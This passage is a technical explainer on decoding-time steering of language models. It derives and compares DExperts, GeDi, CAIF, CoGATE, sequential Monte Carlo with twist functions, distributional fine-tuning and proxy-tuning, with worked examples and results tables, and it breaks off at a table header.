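A product of experts can include an anti-expert, though it is an unusual factor. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, points out that the factors only have to be positive and need not be probabilities, so 1/P⁻ qualifies. An expert can veto a token by giving it a low probability, but because the product divides by P⁻, a low probability from an anti-expert promotes the token, with no upper limit. At α = 1, a P⁻ of 0.01 contributes a factor of 100, and a P⁻ of 0.0001 a factor of 10,000.

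This is a problem because language models estimate tiny probabilities badly. The negative sentiment model in DExperts learned from only 108,800 tokens of film reviews. A token with a true frequency of one in a million would probably not occur there, so fine-tuning gives almost no information about whether its probability should be one in a million or one in ten million. This tenfold error hardly matters for an expert, because the token is very unlikely to be sampled either way, but for an anti-expert at α = 3.2 it changes the token's weight by a factor of about 1,600.

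Two features of DExperts reduce the danger. The expert and the anti-expert start from the same GPT-2 weights, so they probably share many such errors, which cancel in the ratio. DExperts also truncates the base model's distribution before applying the ratio, which removes most of the tokens for which the ratio is unreliable.

A negative exponent also removes a guarantee given in Hinton's 2002 paper. When the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the KL divergence of the weighted product from the true distribution is never larger than the weighted average of the members' own divergences. The difference is log(1/Z), where the normalizing constant Z is at most 1. With an anti-expert, Z can exceed 1, as in the three-token example, where it is 1.75 at α = 1. The inequality then fails, and nothing ensures that the combination is still a good model of text.

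Dekoninck and colleagues limit the effect of a negative exponent with what they call a union operator. It takes the larger of two models' probabilities for each token, then rescales. Instead of subtracting a toxic model from the base model, they subtract the union of the two, with a weight λ just below 1. Their theorem then gives two cases:

- If the toxic model gives a token no more probability than the base model does, the token keeps its original weight.
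- If the toxic model gives it more, its weight is multiplied by (P / P_toxic)^(λ/(1−λ)).

At λ = 0.96 the exponent is 24. A token that is only 10% more likely under the toxic model falls to about a tenth of its weight, and one that is twice as likely falls to almost zero. Tokens that the toxic model makes unlikely gain nothing, so the anti-expert can still suppress tokens but can no longer promote them.

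To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues had three language models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's politics board. In each case, the toxic model was the same model conditioned to be toxic. They compared the union with plain subtraction at a weight of 0.6, which is how they express an earlier method called PREADD. Under their normalisation, this subtraction has the same formula as the anti-expert-only version of DExperts with α = 1.5. Each cell of the table gives the average toxicity score, then the perplexity.

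| Method | Llama 2 13B | Pythia 12B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.264 / 22.9 | 0.269 / 19.8 |
| Subtracting the toxic model | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.183 / 32.4 | 0.190 / 23.1 |
| Subtracting the union, λ = 0.96 | 0.201 / 11.1 | 0.170 / 22.9 | 0.193 / 19.7 |
| The same, plus a toxicity classifier | 0.172 / 11.4 | 0.148 / 23.9 | 0.174 / 20.3 |

The union's main advantage over plain subtraction is fluency, most clearly with Pythia. The difference in toxicity is small, and with MPT it slightly favors plain subtraction. When GPT-4 compared the replies for toxicity and relevance, it chose the union's in 40 to 41% of cases and plain subtraction's in 32 to 38%. Unlike DExperts, these experiments had no separate expert to offset the toxic model's errors, so the union might help DExperts less.

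### From GeDi to DExperts

The relation between the two methods follows by algebra from their published formulas. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the reference model's probabilities for the next token under the desired and the undesired code, and let π be the attribute posterior before that token. Set γ/t and ω to 1, which leaves plain Bayes' rule. The posterior after the token is then

πP⁺ / (πP⁺ + (1 − π)P⁻).

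The π in the numerator is the same for every candidate, so rescaling removes it. GeDi therefore multiplies the base model's probability by

P⁺ / (πP⁺ + (1 − π)P⁻).

The denominator is a mixture of the two predictions, weighted by how likely each class is so far. If r is the DExperts ratio P⁺/P⁻, the factor is r / (πr + 1 − π). As π approaches 0, the factor approaches r, which is DExperts with α = 1. As π approaches 1, the factor approaches 1 for every token, so steering stops.

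The three-token example shows the whole range:

| Candidate | π near 1 (base model) | π = 0.9 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 | π near 0 (DExperts, α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| long | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| dull | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Under Bayes' rule, if the text so far is almost certainly positive, learning that it is positive barely changes the probabilities for the next word. With α = 1, DExperts steers every token as Bayes' rule would if the text so far almost certainly belonged to the wrong class.

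GeDi's factor also treats its two classes differently. It never exceeds 1/π, so at π = 0.5 a token can at most double its weight relative to a neutral one, but it falls to zero as r does. A tiny probability under the desired class can therefore still rule a token out, while a tiny probability under the undesired class can raise its weight only up to the 1/π limit. A token with a spurious ratio of 100 has its weight multiplied by 100 in DExperts at α = 1, but by just under 2 in GeDi at π = 0.5.

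Dividing the posterior for the desired class by the posterior for the undesired one gives another form of the relation:

P(c | h, x) / P(c̄ | h, x) = (π / (1 − π)) × (P⁺ / P⁻)

The left side is the odds that the text has the attribute, and π/(1 − π) is the same for every candidate. With the same reference models and plain Bayes' rule, DExperts multiplies the base model's probability by a power of these odds, while GeDi multiplies it by a power of the probability that the text has the attribute.

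### GeDi's strength at each token

Krause and colleagues divide by the length of the text and use large exponents, so the simple case above doesn't describe GeDi as they ran it. To compare the two methods fairly, we need a common measure of strength, such as the rate at which a token's log-weight rises with its log-ratio, log(P⁺/P⁻). For DExperts this rate is always α.

For GeDi, let s be the log-ratio of the whole text including the candidate, log P(h, x | c) − log P(h, x | c̄), and let p be the posterior after the candidate. With equal priors,

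p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γs/t)),

and GeDi adds ω × log p to the token's log-weight. The derivative of log p with respect to γs/t is 1 − p. The candidate's own log-ratio is one of the terms in s, so raising it by a small amount raises γs/t by γ/t times that amount. Multiplying the pieces gives GeDi's local strength:

ωγ(1 − p) / t

Unequal priors add a constant inside the exponential and leave this result unchanged.

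The local strength falls as the length t grows. With the published sentiment settings of ω = 30 and γ = 1, and a posterior of 0.5, it is 3 at the fifth token, 1.5 at the tenth, 0.75 at the twentieth and 0.15 at the hundredth. It exceeds 2, the α that Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, only for the first seven tokens. A strength of 2 at the hundredth token would require an ω of 400.

The history of the text matters less, because p depends on the average log-ratio per token when γ = 1. If the text so far has favoured the positive class by an average of 0.5 per token, p is 0.62 and the strength at the hundredth token is 0.11. If it has favoured the negative class by the same amount, p is 0.38 and the strength is 0.19. GeDi therefore steers a text that has drifted the wrong way harder than one that is on course, but less than twice as hard. Without the division by length, the strength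 would be almost zero for the text on course and almost 30 for the one that has drifted.

The formula also explains the earlier example of a token that is a thousand times more likely under the negative code. At the hundredth token, GeDi lowers its relative chances by 55%, as DExperts would with an α of about 0.115.

DExperts has no such feedback and applies the same α at every token, however positive the text has become. This may not matter in continuations of 20 tokens, but in a long text DExperts could keep adding praise after the attribute is obvious. GeDi has the opposite weakness of steering too little late in a text, although its filter, which the formula leaves out, can still have a strong effect there.

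### Combining probabilities or estimating a class

Liu and colleagues attribute DExperts' advantage over GeDi to combining the models' probabilities directly instead of using them to estimate a class. But the DExperts ratio is itself an estimate of the class odds, up to a constant, so the contrast is less sharp than this explanation suggests. DExperts uses the class odds where GeDi uses the class probability, and GeDi also divides by length and applies a filter. Liu and colleagues' experiments changed all of these at once, so they can't show which difference mattered.

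Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, reach the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. Their method, CAIF, uses an ordinary toxicity classifier and no reference language model. At each step, CAIF scores the base model's 100 most likely tokens with the classifier, reweights them, and samples from the top 20. They steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, generating 25 continuations for each, and measured toxicity with a different classifier from the one used for steering.

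| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 43.1% | 25.5 | 0.58 |
| GeDi | 11.2% | 60.0 | 0.62 |
| DExperts | 7.5% | 32.4 | 0.58 |
| DExperts, sampling from 20 tokens | 6.4% | 20.2 | 0.53 |
| CAIF | 3.3% | 15.0 | 0.52 |

So estimating a class can work better than combining language models, at least against toxicity. The comparison is not entirely even, though, because sampling from 20 tokens lowers perplexity by itself, as the two rows for DExperts show, and also makes the text less varied. On the most toxic prompts, those with a score above 0.75, DExperts had a lower toxicity probability than CAIF, but its perplexity rose steeply.

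In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Sitdikov and colleagues compared two formulas for avoiding toxicity. Let q be the classifier's probability that a text is toxic. The natural formula, which GeDi uses, multiplies the language model's probabilities by (1 − q)^α, the probability of the desired class raised to a power. The other multiplies them by q^(−α), the probability of the undesired class raised to a negative power. On 1,000 non-toxic prompts, with the same classifier, the negative exponent gave significantly less toxicity and better perplexity.

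The likely reason is that 1 − q hardly changes while q is small. With an exponent of 5, if a token raises q from 0.01 to 0.1, (1 − q)^α falls by a factor of only 1.6, while q^(−α) falls by a factor of 100,000. Most candidates after a non-toxic prompt are in this range, where GeDi's factor is also nearly constant. DExperts, like q^(−α), is sensitive to changes in q here because the odds of being non-toxic, (1 − q)/q, are close to 1/q when q is small.

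This supports the DExperts formula more than its developers' explanation for it. The gain seems to come from a score that keeps distinguishing between fairly safe tokens, and a classifier can supply such a score as well as a pair of language models can. The evidence is indirect because CAIF and GeDi use different classifiers. A direct test would keep the reference models and the truncation rule fixed, change only whether the score uses odds or probability, and compare the results over a range of steering strengths.

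### Ratios and the expert's confidence

A ratio of 6 can come from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, or from 0.0006 and 0.0001. DExperts applies the same multiplier in both cases, although the second ratio is much less trustworthy. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that a ratio or difference measures how strongly an expert favors a token, but not whether the expert is reliable at that point.

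To generate code without security flaws, they start from CoSec+, which pairs a large code model with a small expert trained on secure code. At each step, CoSec+ draws a token from the expert and divides the base model's probability for that token by the expert's. If the ratio is above 0.3, CoSec+ keeps the token. Otherwise, it draws one from the base model instead.

Hu and colleagues prove that this test favours an unsure expert. If the expert gives its token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.2, the ratio is 0.22, and CoSec+ rejects the token. If the expert gives its token only 0.01 and the base model gives it 0.005, the ratio is 0.5, and CoSec+ accepts it. In the extreme case, the expert spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, so its choice of token carries no information about security. With 50,000 tokens, CoSec+ then accepts any token to which the base model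 gives a probability of more than six in a million. If 5,000 tokens pass that threshold, CoSec+ inserts one of them at random in a tenth of the steps.

CoGATE adds a gate before the test. The gate measures the expert's confidence, either by the highest probability the expert assigns to any token or by how concentrated its whole distribution is. The second measure is 1 − H/log V, where H is the entropy of the expert's distribution (a measure of how spread out it is) and V is the vocabulary size. CoGATE uses the expert only if this confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the base model generates the token alone.

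The hardest test was CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to check that it both works and avoids a particular vulnerability. The table gives the success rate with ten attempts.

| Base model | Unsteered | CoSec+ | Gate: highest probability | Gate: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 27.5 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 33.1 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 34.6 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| StarCoder 1B | 27.9 | 31.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
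| StarCoder 7B | 29.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30.2 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.0 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 56.8 |

The entropy gate beat CoSec+ with every model. Its lead generally grew at higher temperatures, which flatten the expert's distribution and so make low-confidence proposals more common. Hu and colleagues also continued programs from the same point with and without the expert's token. With a confidence threshold of 0.1, the expert's tokens did more harm than good, while thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7 gave the best results. Above 0.9, the expert almost never contributed a token.

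Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Hu and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise this score on separate development tasks, while CoSec+ kept its fixed threshold of 0.3. The gate also failed badly in one case, cutting StarCoder 1B's share of secure programs from 56.4% to 37.7% on vulnerabilities that the expert had seen in training.

Hu and colleagues extend their criticism to DExperts, but their proofs cover only the accept-or-reject test in CoSec+, and the criticism applies less to DExperts. If its expert and anti-expert both spread probability evenly across all tokens, every ratio is 1 and the base model's distribution doesn't change. The same holds for GeDi's two codes. The anti-expert-only version of DExperts, however, does change the distribution. With an evenly spread anti-expert and α = 2, it cubes the base model's probabilities, which in the three-token example raises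 "long" from 0.50 to 0.78 for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

DExperts can still go wrong when its two reference models are uncertain in different ways, because the ratio of their probabilities then reflects noise. A gate could help, but the measures in CoGATE might not work for ordinary prose. A model of positive reviews may divide its probability among "great", "wonderful", "delightful" and a dozen similar words, so its highest probability can be low even when its guidance is good.

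Sitdikov and colleagues used a different gate, letting their classifier intervene only where the entropy of the base model's distribution was above a threshold, on the theory that low-entropy tokens contribute little to the meaning. Steering about half of the tokens controlled toxicity almost as well as steering all of them. On neutral sentiment prompts it matched full steering, though it needed a larger exponent. The two gates could be used together, since one depends on how uncertain the base model is and the other on whether the expert has a clear preference.

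## Choosing token by token versus scoring the whole text

GeDi and DExperts rescale the combined probabilities to sum to one at every token. Hinton's product of experts for sequences multiplies the probabilities of whole sequences and rescales only once. The two procedures produce different distributions, even with the same models and exponents.

### A two-step example

Suppose two models generate two-token texts. Both give A and B a probability of 0.5 as the first token. After A, both give C a probability of 1. After B, the first model gives D 0.9 and E 0.1, while the second gives D 0.1 and E 0.9.

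With token-level normalisation, the products for A and B are both 0.25, so each becomes 0.5 after rescaling. After B, the products for D and E are both 0.09, so each also becomes 0.5. For the string-level distribution, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each complete text and divide by the sum of these products, 0.295.

| Text | First model | Second model | Product | String-level | Token-level |
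|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| B D | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| B E | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Every text that starts with B is unlikely under one of the models. This doesn't show at the first step, because the models still agree there. At the second step, their disagreement makes the products low (0.09), but rescaling the products to 0.5 removes this information.

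The same distortion occurs when a program enforces a rule by removing forbidden tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The valid texts 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3. Removing only the digits that would break the rule gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because half of the texts start with 1 and those can only be completed as 100.

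### The missing factor

To sample from the string-level distribution one token at a time, we would need a third factor:

P(x | h) ∝ P₁(x | h) × P₂(x | h) × F(h, x), where F(h, x) = Σ P₁(y | h, x) × P₂(y | h, x), summed over every continuation y.

F is the probability that the two models would produce the same continuation if sampled independently. It is 1 after A, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after B. Since A and B are otherwise equally likely, A's share of the probability is 1/1.18, or about 85%.

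Bayes' rule contains the same kind of factor. If we replace the second model's probability for a text with a classifier's probability that the finished text has the attribute, F becomes the attribute posterior. FUDGE estimates this factor, but a token-level product of language models leaves it out. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) calls finding a tractable approximation of this factor a key challenge in controllable generation.

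The size of the distortion depends on the exponents. With exponents of ½ instead of 1, the sum after B is √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6, and A's share falls from 85% to 62.5%. Exponents of 1 also make F smaller when the models spread their probability over more continuations. If two identical models each spread it evenly over 100 continuations, F is only 0.01. With exponents of ½, F is always 1 for identical models, so the distortion disappears.

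### Anti-experts

For DExperts, the missing factor is the base model's average of the ratio between the expert and the anti-expert over all continuations:

F(h, x) = Σ P(y | h, x) × (P⁺(y | h, x) / P⁻(y | h, x))^α

There is no distortion if the anti-expert is identical to the base model and α = 1. P and P⁻ then cancel, so the product is P⁺, the expert's own distribution. Its probabilities already sum to one at every step, so F is 1 everywhere. By the same reasoning, the distortion at α = 1 should be small if the anti-expert's predictions are close to the base model's. This reasoning does not apply at other values of α.

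When the anti-expert differs from the base model, the correction can work in the opposite direction from the first example. Suppose that all three models again give A and B 0.5 each and are certain of C after A. After B, the base model gives D and E 0.5 each, the expert gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the anti-expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is 9 for D and 1/9 for E, so F is 4.56 after B and 1 after A. At α = 1, DExperts starts with B half the time, while a string-level version would do so 82% of the time, because the text can still express the attribute after B.

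That may be what the user wants, but it would also make the anti-expert's errors more harmful. If the anti-expert wrongly gives a single continuation almost no probability, that continuation could dominate the sum and steer the text towards itself from the first token.

A string-level version of DExperts could also favour long texts. In the three-token example from the section on GeDi, the products at α = 1 add up to 1.75. If every step had this sum, ten extra tokens would multiply a text's weight by about 270, compared with token-level normalisation. An ordinary product of two models favours short texts instead, because its sums never exceed 1.

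### Physicists and authors

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two procedures on GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave the model two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities. The product should favour people who are both physicists and authors.

They generated 200 completions with a search guided by the token-level product, then scored each completion at both the token level and the string level. Compared with the string-level scores, the token-level scores were too high for "a great guy." and too low for "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely next token after both prompts, so it scores well at the first step. But so many phrases can follow it that any particular one has a low probability under both prompts.

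As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions with the explicit prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the string-level scores. Their correlation with the token-level scores was 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This striking contrast comes from only one pair of prompts, one small model and completions that the token-level search had selected. Both exponents were also set to 1, which produces the larger distortion in the two-step example.

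### Sequential Monte Carlo

Nobody can compute the string-level distribution exactly for ordinary models, because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible texts. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates it by writing several drafts, or "particles", side by side. Each round has three steps:

1. **Extend.** The program adds one token to every draft, drawn from the token-level product.
2. **Weight.** It multiplies each draft's weight by the sum of the products at that step, which is the number that token-level normalisation divides by and then discards.
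3. **Resample.** If the weights have become uneven, the program draws a new set of drafts from the old one, choosing each draft with a probability proportional to its weight. Drafts with high weights are likely to appear several times, and drafts with low weights tend to disappear. All the weights are then equal again.

The rounds continue until every draft is complete. In the two-step example, about five of ten drafts start with A and five with B. The sum at the first step is 0.5 for all ten, so their weights stay equal. At the second step, the sum is 1 after A and 0.18 after B, which gives the A drafts a total weight of 5 and the B drafts 0.9. After resampling, 85% of the drafts start with A on average, as in the string-level distribution.

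To decide when to resample, Chan and colleagues compute the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. They resample when it falls below 90% of the number of drafts. Here it is 6.7, so they would resample.

With a single draft, the method is the same as token-level sampling because there is nothing to compare. As the number of drafts grows, the results converge to the string-level distribution. But resampling can only copy existing drafts. If the best opening has a 1% probability under the token-level product, ten drafts will include it in only about one run in ten.

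### Accuracy and cost

Chan and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with checkable answers: producing JSON data that fits a given schema, sorting words alphabetically, and turning questions into SQL database queries. They used 100 examples of each. In most experiments, the two models were the same model given two different instructions. They tried combining the probabilities by taking the minimum, the product, the average and the maximum.

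The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the nine task-model pairs. For each combined system, it gives the result with that system's best combination rule.

| Task and model | Better single prompt | Token-level | 10 drafts | 25 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| JSON, Phi-4 14B | 83.5 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| JSON, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 88.6 | 88.9 | 89.1 |
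| Sorting, Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Sorting, Phi-4 14B | 27.7 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 28.6 |
| Sorting, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 42.7 |
| SQL, Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| SQL, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4 | 43.6 | 41.9 | 42.0 |

Where combining the prompts helps, token-level sampling already achieves most of the gain. Using ten drafts does slightly better than token-level sampling in four rows and worse in the other four, and most of these differences are within the margin of error. Increasing the number of drafts from 10 to 25 never changes the result by more than half a point.

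Chan and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They report that with the minimum and the product, accuracy tends to rise over the first few drafts and level off by about ten. They also estimated how close each run came to the string-level distribution and correlated that with accuracy on individual questions. For the product, the average correlation was positive for every combination of task and model, but ranged from only 0.03 to 0.31. They cite similar evidence from *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), which combines a language model with checks on form and meaning instead of with a second language model.

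Getting closer to the string-level distribution helps only if that distribution is good. Averaging two models' probabilities for whole texts gives exactly the average of their accuracies. On the sorting task with Llama, averaging token by token scored 41.2%. Using ten drafts to get closer to the string-level average lowered the score to 37.4%, almost exactly the mean of the two prompts' scores.

The method is also slow. Llama took 0.8 seconds per JSON document with one prompt and 2.3 seconds with the token-level combination, but 15 seconds with 10 drafts, 33 with 25 and 104 with 75. A version for DExperts would have to run three models on every draft. Little theory exists on how many drafts a task needs. Golowich, Chen and colleagues write in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that the field lacks any principled understanding of how accuracy trades off against computation in methods of this kind.

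### Twist functions

Zhao and colleagues reduce the number of drafts by training a network to estimate the missing factor. They call the estimate a twist function. For an attribute, the ideal twist is the attribute posterior, so FUDGE's classifier is a twist function too.

The program can use a twist in two steps. In the weighting step, it multiplies a draft's weight by the twist's new value divided by its previous one, so it keeps promising drafts even before the attribute appears in the text. In the extension step, it can multiply each candidate token's probability by the twist, as FUDGE does. When a draft is complete, the classifier's score for the whole text replaces the twist in the weight. Because of this replacement, an inaccurate twist makes sampling less efficient, but the result still converges to the right distribution with enough drafts.

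Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a rare event. They had a small model trained on children's stories continue "Once upon a time, there was a", and counted a story only if a classifier was more than 99% certain that it was toxic. Generating stories until one qualified could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When the twist affected only resampling, the method needed many drafts to come close to the exact distribution. When the twist's estimate of the future also guided the choice of tokens, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer drafts, and resampling made no noticeable difference.

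They then compared ways of training the twist, including FUDGE's. Their own contrastive method raises the twist's value for the beginnings of texts from the target distribution and lowers it for beginnings that the current twist makes too common. They approximated texts from the target distribution by generating complete texts and weighting them by the classifier's scores. They also tested DPG and PPO, which train new weights for the language model instead of a twist.

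The table gives the KL divergence of the generated texts from the target, where lower is better. The first target was toxic stories, this time without the 99% threshold. The second was one-star reviews by GPT-2 Medium that started with "I bought this".

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Twist, contrastive training | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Twist, trained by reinforcement learning | 1.52 | 0.94 |
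| Twist, SIXO training | 1.71 | 0.73 |
| Twist, FUDGE training | 3.24 | 1.01 |
| New weights, DPG | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| New weights, PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 |

FUDGE is trained to learn the same ideal twist as the contrastive method, so its results are worse because it learned that twist less accurately. The best twists came about as close to the target as fine-tuned models did.

*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) also found that a learned estimate did better than repeated sampling. It steered a diffusion model, which doesn't write from left to right, towards toxic text. A method that had learned to estimate the future in advance did better than sequential Monte Carlo with fresh estimates at every step. The paper's own learned method did best for the same amount of computation.

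### Training a model towards a target for whole texts

Another solution is to define the target distribution over whole texts and train a new model to match it. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) starts with requirements such as "every text is about sports" or "half of the texts mention a female character". The target is the distribution that meets these requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. This is the same kind of optimisation that produces weighted products, applied to whole texts.

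If every text must have the attribute, the solution is the base model's distribution with all other texts removed, which is also what exact Bayes' rule gives. If only a certain share must have it, the solution multiplies the probability of each text with the attribute by a constant, exp(λ), and rescales. For example, 7.4% of the biographies written by one model were about women. Raising that share to 50% requires multiplying the weight of each biography about a woman by about 12.5 relative to the others, so λ is about 2.5. Conditioning on an attribute cannot set a target share, because it applies to each text separately.

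Khalifa and colleagues then train a copy of the base model towards this target with a version of DPG. They draw texts from a sampler, which at first is the base model, and weight each text by its target weight divided by the sampler's probability for it. They train the copy to make the heavily weighted texts more likely. Whenever the copy gets closer to the target than the sampler is, it replaces the sampler, so texts with a rare attribute become more common among the samples.

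In 17 experiments, every text had to contain a certain word or a word from a list, or belong to a class such as "very positive". The new models stayed closer to GPT-2 and wrote more varied text than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, one of which produced the same sentence, a thank-you for supporting local journalism, in all 10,000 samples. But after 30,000 training steps, some of the new models' texts still didn't meet the requirement.

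They also fell short of several goals for the share of biographies about particular groups. The share about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, short of the 50% goal. When Khalifa and colleagues set goals for four professions at once, the share about science rose from 1.5% to about 20%, short of its 40% goal, while the share about sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its 10% goal.

A model trained this way generates at the normal speed and needs no reference models. But it has the usual drawbacks of further training, and users can't adjust the steering strength during generation the way they can with α or ω.

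### Evidence on attribute control

These experiments give little evidence about whether correcting the distortion would improve GeDi or DExperts. Chan and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, and they combined models without an anti-expert. Zhao and colleagues studied toxicity and sentiment, but they measured the distance from a target distribution instead of asking people to judge the texts, and they left out GeDi and DExperts.

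The closest comparison is the detoxification table in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*. There, TRACE and the paper's own method, which both look ahead, have much lower toxicity than DExperts at a similar perplexity. However, the DExperts score dates from 2021 and has a different baseline.

Comparing each method with its own baseline removes part of this problem. If every prompt carries the same risk, DExperts cut the share of toxic continuations about fivefold and TRACE about 18-fold. This suggests that looking ahead helps, but TRACE also scores toxicity differently, which may explain part of its advantage. FUDGE looks ahead too, yet its toxicity probability in the same table is 0.371, compared with 0.128 for DExperts, so estimates of how the text will continue have to be accurate to be useful.

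The benefit of looking ahead probably depends on the attribute. It clearly helped FUDGE in Yang and Klein's topic experiment, where success depended on words that might appear much later. Toxicity and sentiment often show in single words, and most of the tests used continuations of only about 20 tokens, so lookahead has less to add.

A direct test would run DExperts with 10 or 25 drafts, weight them by the sums it normally discards, and compare the results with ordinary DExperts at the same α. It should also include a simpler method that uses the same computation: generating 10 or 25 ordinary DExperts texts and having a classifier pick the best. None of these studies ran such a test.

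## Transferring fine-tuning from small models to large ones

In DExperts, the expert and the anti-expert differ in an attribute such as toxicity, but the formula works for any difference between two models. If the expert is a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions and the anti-expert is the same model before fine-tuning, the difference between their logits is the change that fine-tuning made to them. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds this difference to the logits of a larger, untuned model, a method it calls proxy-tuning.

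### One formula, two readings

Let z be the logits of the large untuned model, z⁺ those of the small tuned model and z⁻ those of the small untuned model. Proxy-tuning is the DExperts rule with α = 1:

softmax(z + z⁺ − z⁻)

The expression z + (z⁺ − z⁻) adds the change from tuning a small model to the large model's logits. It can also be written as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which adds the effect of greater size to the small tuned model's logits. This second form resembles contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts a small model's logits from a large model's.

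An example in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) uses a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model can tell that the answer should be a place, but it doesn't know which one. The large untuned model knows the facts but may give the year instead. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Effect of tuning | Effect of size | Result |
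|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.48 | × 1.92 | × 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.48 | × 1.92 | × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 | × 0.08 | × 1.2 | 0.06 |

Multiplying the first column by the effect of tuning gives the same products as multiplying the third by the effect of size. The correct answer, Paris, has the largest product, although the large model gave the year the highest probability and the small tuned model gave the cities equal probabilities.

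As with DExperts, the models only have to share a vocabulary, so they can come from different families.

### The log-ratio as a reward

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use the same formula under the name emulated fine-tuning. They derive it from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce responses with a high reward. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point, so training looks for the distribution P over complete responses y that maximises

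the average of r(y) − β × KL(P ‖ P_base),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. DExperts strikes the same balance at each token, and the solution for whole responses has the same form:

P(y) = P_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

The formula also works in reverse. Given any tuned model, define the reward as

r(y) = β × log(P_tuned(y) / P_base(y)).

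Putting this into the solution returns P_tuned exactly, with Z = 1. Every tuned model is therefore the best possible result of training on its own log-ratio, even if its developers trained it on example responses rather than with a reward. This is an algebraic identity, so it doesn't guarantee that the log-ratio is a sensible measure of quality for responses the small model would rarely write.

Emulated fine-tuning takes the reward from the small pair of models and the starting point from the large one:

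P(y) ∝ P_large(y) × P_small, tuned(y) / P_small(y)

### What exact transfer requires

The result equals the large model tuned directly if tuning would multiply each response's probability by the same factor in both models, up to a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. This would hold if both models were trained to the optimum on the same reward with the same β. The result is also exact if the large and small models are identical, because P_large and P_small then cancel.

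Mitchell and colleagues approximate this distribution by normalising at every token, as DExperts and proxy-tuning do. This should distort the distribution only slightly where the large and small untuned models make similar predictions, but the large model is useful only where their predictions differ.

Transferring fine-tuning token by token can go wrong even if both models are trained perfectly on the same reward. An optimally tuned model raises a token's probability according to how well its untuned version would do after that token. Suppose the reward makes correct answers ten times as likely relative to wrong ones. One opening word leads to a careful derivation, which the small model gets right 10% of the time and the large model 80%. Another leads to a quick guess, which both get right 20% of the time. Tuning would favour the guess by a factor of about 1.5 in the small model, but the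 derivation by a factor of about 2.9 in the large one. Proxy-tuning applies the small model's change to the large model, so it would push the large model towards guessing.

### Instruction-following with Llama 2

Liu, Han and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Llama 2, which Meta released in untuned and chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered the untuned 13B and 70B models using the 7B chat model as the expert and the untuned 7B model as the anti-expert. The prompts contained no worked examples. The table gives percentages for the 70B model.

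| Benchmark | 7B chat | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
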